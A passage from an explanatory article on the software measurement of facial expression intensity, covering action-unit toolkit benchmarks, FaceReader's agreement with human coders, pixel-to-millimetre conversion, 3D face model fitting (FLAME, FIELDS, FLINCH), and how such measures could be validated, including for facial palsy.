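*Trend-Aware Supervision* (2025) lists older programs with ICCs between 0.33 and 0.54 on DISFA. Yu and colleagues reach 0.70, with a mean squared error of 0.194, or a typical error of about 0.44 of a grade. Most of the units are absent from most of the frames, and a program can easily get those right by predicting zero, so a small average error does not necessarily mean that it measures movement precisely.

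Several toolkits let researchers run this kind of analysis without training a network. The developers of *OpenAHBU* tested their own and some others on the same material:

| Toolkit | Detection F1, BP4D | Detection F1, DISFA | Intensity ICC, BP4D | Intensity ICC, DISFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 69.5 | 48.0 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 27.8 | 73.1 | – | – |
| LibreFace 2.0 | 66.8 | 33.7 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
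| OpenAHBU | 67.4 | 73.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

LibreFace 2.0 has the highest ICC in the table, 0.89 on DISFA, but its developers trained it on DISFA data, so it may have learned from some of the test faces. Its 0.54 on BP4D is probably a better guide to its performance, even though they also trained it on BP4D data.

OpenFace 3.0's score of 27.8 on BP4D may reflect missing outputs more than poor detection. A program that scored 67 on five of BP4D's twelve action units, and zero on the seven it didn't report, would average 28. Unlike OpenFace 2.0, the new version also doesn't estimate intensity.

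OpenAHBU has the most consistent results, but its developers trained it on other people from the same collections. Its F1 fell to about 30 on CK+, a collection of posed expressions, and 32 on the very brief expressions in CASME II, although its training data included part of both. This table doesn't show how any of the four would perform with a new camera and new people.

### FaceReader against human coders

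Noldus's FaceReader labels emotions and rates the intensity of action units from 0 to 1. Skiendziel and colleagues compared version 7 with their coders' grades. The conditions were favourable because the volunteers copied reference photographs of six emotions under good lighting and repeated each expression until it looked right.

The program labeled the emotion correctly in 79 percent of the clips. Calibrating it on each person's neutral face raised this only to 80 percent. The program recognized every happy face but only about half of the frightened ones, and it mislabeled a third of the frightened faces as surprised.

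The average F1 across the 20 action units was 0.63, and eleven units passed the 0.70 that human candidates need for certification. This average gives rare units as much weight as common ones. Pooling the published counts for all 20 units, which is closer to how coders calculate their own agreement, gives about 0.69. The two human coders had reached 0.83.

The comparison of intensities is more relevant to measurement. FaceReader's scores correlated with the coders' grades at 0.71 for raised inner brows in sad faces and 0.72 for raised upper eyelids in surprised ones, but at only 0.08 for the lip corners in happy faces. Nearly all of those smiles were broad, with an average grade of 4 out of 5, so there was little variation for the program to track. The study therefore shows that FaceReader can detect broad smiles, but not whether it can measure small differences between them.

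FaceReader reported closed eyes (AU43) in 355 of the 480 clips, while the coders reported them in one. The researchers used the program's highest value from each clip, so a blink counted as closed eyes, whereas the coders judged a single still at the peak of the expression. Calculating pain scores this way would add a point for most of the faces.

### From pixels to millimetres

Measuring distances avoids the uneven spacing of grades. Suppose a woman's lip corner is 9 pixels higher in a photograph of her smiling than in one of her at rest, measured against the line between her eyes. Her pupils are 90 pixels apart in the photographs and 63 millimetres apart in reality. Each pixel represents 63/90 = 0.7 millimetres, so the lip corner has risen 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 millimetres.

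Suppose she makes the same smile with her head turned 30 degrees to the side. The lip corner still rises about 9 pixels, because turning the head doesn't shorten vertical distances. But the distance between her eyes shrinks to 90 × cos 30°, or 78 pixels. The same calculation now gives 0.81 millimetres per pixel and a rise of 7.3 millimetres, about 15 percent more than when she faced the camera.

Software can correct for this if the angle is known. In two standard tests, the networks of Yu and colleagues estimated how far a head had turned with an average error of about 3 degrees. If a program estimated the 30-degree turn as 33 degrees, the corrected result would be 6.1 millimetres instead of 6.3, a much smaller error than the one the correction removed.

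If the program assumes that everyone's pupils are 63 millimetres apart, its measurements will be about 9 percent too high for a person whose pupils are 58 millimetres apart. A smile also pulls the lip corners outwards and back towards the ears, and a front view hardly shows the backward movement.

The software also locates the lip corner imprecisely. Suppose its estimate of the position has a standard error of one pixel in each photograph. The difference between the two positions then has a standard error of √2 pixels, or about 1 millimetre, and a 95 percent margin of about ±1.9 millimetres. That margin gives a range of 4.4 to 8.2 millimetres for this smile, before counting any other errors.

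### Fitting a 3D face to a picture

A 3D face model can deal with pose, scale and depth together. FLAME, one of the most widely used, describes a head as a mesh of 5,023 points. The positions of the points come from a sum:

V = T + β₁S₁ + … + β₃₀₀S₃₀₀ + ψ₁E₁ + … + ψ₁₀₀E₁₀₀

T is an average head. Each S is a way people's heads differ, and each E is a way a face changes with expression. The identity coefficients β determine how much of each S to add to T, and the expression coefficients ψ determine how much of each E to add. Further numbers set the rotation of the head, jaw and eyes.

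Software can fit the model to a photograph by starting with a drawing of the average head and adjusting the coefficients until the drawing matches the photograph. Many newer systems use a network trained to predict the coefficients in one step. Either way, the expression part of the sum and the rotation of the jaw should together give the movement of every point on the face, without head pose or identity.

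Identity and expression are hard to separate because they can produce the same picture. Suppose a much simpler model in which one unit of identity (β) raises the lip corners by 2 millimetres and one unit of expression (ψ) raises them by 3. A photograph showing lip corners 6 millimetres higher than average could be of a person with an upturned mouth at rest (β = 3, ψ = 0) or a person with an average mouth who is smiling (β = 0, ψ = 2). A real smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, which helps to separate the two, but only slightly when the smile is faint.

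A neutral photograph of the same person removes much of the ambiguity. If it shows the lip corners 2 millimetres above average, β is 1, and expression accounts for the remaining 4 millimetres. Wang, Bruckert and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent with 3D recordings in *Capturing Dynamics*, fitting the identity coefficients to the neutral first frame and keeping them fixed for the rest of the sequence.

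### What FIELDS adds

Most networks that predict these coefficients learn from photographs alone. Training rewards them when the drawn face resembles the photograph, but that resemblance doesn't guarantee that the 3D shape is right. One system, EMOCA, also requires an emotion recognition network to respond the same way to the drawing and the photograph, and exaggerating the expression is an easy way to achieve this.

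*FIELDS* (Ling, Shi and Kjellström, 2025) adds direct 3D supervision. It fits FLAME to the 3D scans in BP4D to get expression coefficients based on measured shape, and penalises the network when the coefficients it predicts from the ordinary photograph differ from those. It also trains the coefficients to predict emotion labels, valence and arousal.

The table shows the average error on six people who were not in the network's training data. The first two columns give the error after correcting for head position and rotation, and the last two give the error after also correcting for head size.

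| System | Whole head | Lips | Whole head, size corrected | Lips, size corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOCA | 6.6 mm | 9.3 mm | 4.3 mm | 7.2 mm |
| SMIRK | 6.2 mm | 5.9 mm | 4.3 mm | 6.5 mm |
| TEASER | 6.4 mm | 6.6 mm | 4.2 mm | 6.0 mm |
| FIELDS | 5.7 mm | 6.5 mm | 3.9 mm | 5.9 mm |

FIELDS has the lowest error in three of the four columns, but an error of about 6 millimetres at the lips is as large as the whole smile in the pixel example. Some of this error comes from getting the person's permanent face shape wrong, and subtracting a reconstruction of the same person's neutral face might cancel that part. How much would cancel is unknown because Ling and colleagues tested shapes, not displacements.

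The emotion training made the coefficients better at predicting labels but slightly less accurate at describing the face. With neither supervision from the scans nor emotion training, the error for the whole head was 6.25 millimetres. Supervision from the scans alone reduced it to 5.47, and adding the emotion training raised it to 5.72.

Even so, a small network that used only the coefficients chose the right AffectNet label 56 percent of the time, compared with a little over 68 percent for the best programs that use the picture itself. Fine wrinkles, which a mesh of this size can't represent, may account for part of the difference. The reference shapes are also FLAME fits, so the test doesn't count anything that FLAME can't represent. FIELDS doesn't use the frames before and after each photograph.

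### What a quantitative measure needs

A measurement starts with a defined quantity and a unit. Sribabu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *FLINCH*, provide one for the whole face. They remove the head's own motion, find how far each of 1,787 points has moved from the person's neutral face, and take the root mean square:

intensity = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

where d is the distance that each point has moved. The result is in millimetres and has a true zero. They call expressions between 0.1 and 0.3 millimetres subtle, those up to 1 millimetre mild, those up to 3 moderate and anything above that large.

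A single intensity value for the whole face can be low even when one region moves a lot. If 90 points around the lip corners move 6 millimetres and the rest of the 1,787 points stay still, the intensity is only about 1.3 millimetres. Sribabu and colleagues therefore also label regions of the face separately.

Existing face models lose part of the smaller movements. Developers usually build these models to minimise the average squared error, in which a 3-millimetre error counts a hundred times as much as a 0.3-millimetre one, so the models mainly describe large expressions. In a test on subtle eyelid movements, the 2023 version of FLAME kept 86 percent of the movement, while FLINCH, which has a separate set of expression shapes for each of four levels of movement, kept 99 percent. Small movements are common. In headset recordings of people who were suppressing their expressions, the movement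 was below 1 millimetre in 69 percent of the frames that showed any expression. But these accuracy tests start from 3D scans, and a program that has only a photograph must first recover the face's shape.

There is strong evidence for comparing a face with the same person's neutral expression. Wang and colleagues made 2,869 animated 3D face sequences by weakening or exaggerating recorded expressions, and collected more than 90,000 ratings of how intense they looked, from 1 to 5. Two of their three networks failed to learn the ratings from the raw pictures or point positions. Both succeeded once the person's neutral face was subtracted first, and the better one had an average error of 0.14 points. The target was perceived intensity and the faces were clean animations, so the error would probably be larger on real video. FaceReader's calibration changes only its emotion labels, not its action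 unit values.

That experiment also supports invariance to identity, since the error rose only to 0.15 on faces the network had not seen. The evidence for invariance to pose is weaker. Programs can estimate head angle quite well, but none of these studies filmed one expression from several angles and compared the displacements.

FaceReader gives identical results when it analyses the same file twice, as Skiendziel and colleagues point out, while a human coder may not. A useful measure should also give nearly the same result for two recordings of the same expression made with different cameras or on different days, but none of the studies above tested this.

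The reported errors in measuring facial movement are averages over many faces and don't include the uncertainty of each measurement. The error for one blurred or half-turned face may be much larger.

Validation requires an independent reference. Expert coders are the most common one, and the FaceReader study shows that they are useful but limited, because their grades are ordinal. 3D scans and motion capture, which tracks markers on the skin, provide distances. Electromyography records muscle activity through electrodes on the skin above a muscle such as the zygomatic major. It can detect contractions too weak to see, but it measures voltage, which depends on where the electrodes sit and doesn't convert directly into millimetres. It could still show whether a program's estimates rise and fall with muscle activity. The studies above compared their programs with coders, raters or scans, and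 none used electromyography.

Facial palsy is a weakness or paralysis that usually affects one side of the face. Doctors often grade it on the House–Brackmann scale, which has six steps from normal to total paralysis. Measuring movement in millimetres could show recovery too small to change the grade. Suppose the healthy lip corner rises 6.3 millimetres and the affected one 2.1, a third as far. An error in the assumed distance between the eyes would not change this ratio, because it would alter both measurements by the same factor.

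Tracking recovery is harder because, with the one-pixel error from the earlier example, the difference between two visits has a 95 percent margin of about ±2.7 millimetres. A doctor couldn't tell whether an increase from 2.1 to 3.1 millimetres was a real improvement or due to chance. Averaging nine smiles at each visit would reduce the margin to about ±0.9 millimetres if the errors were independent and the patient smiled equally hard each time. None of the studies above tested people with facial palsy, and a face model trained mainly on healthy people may represent a one-sided smile poorly.
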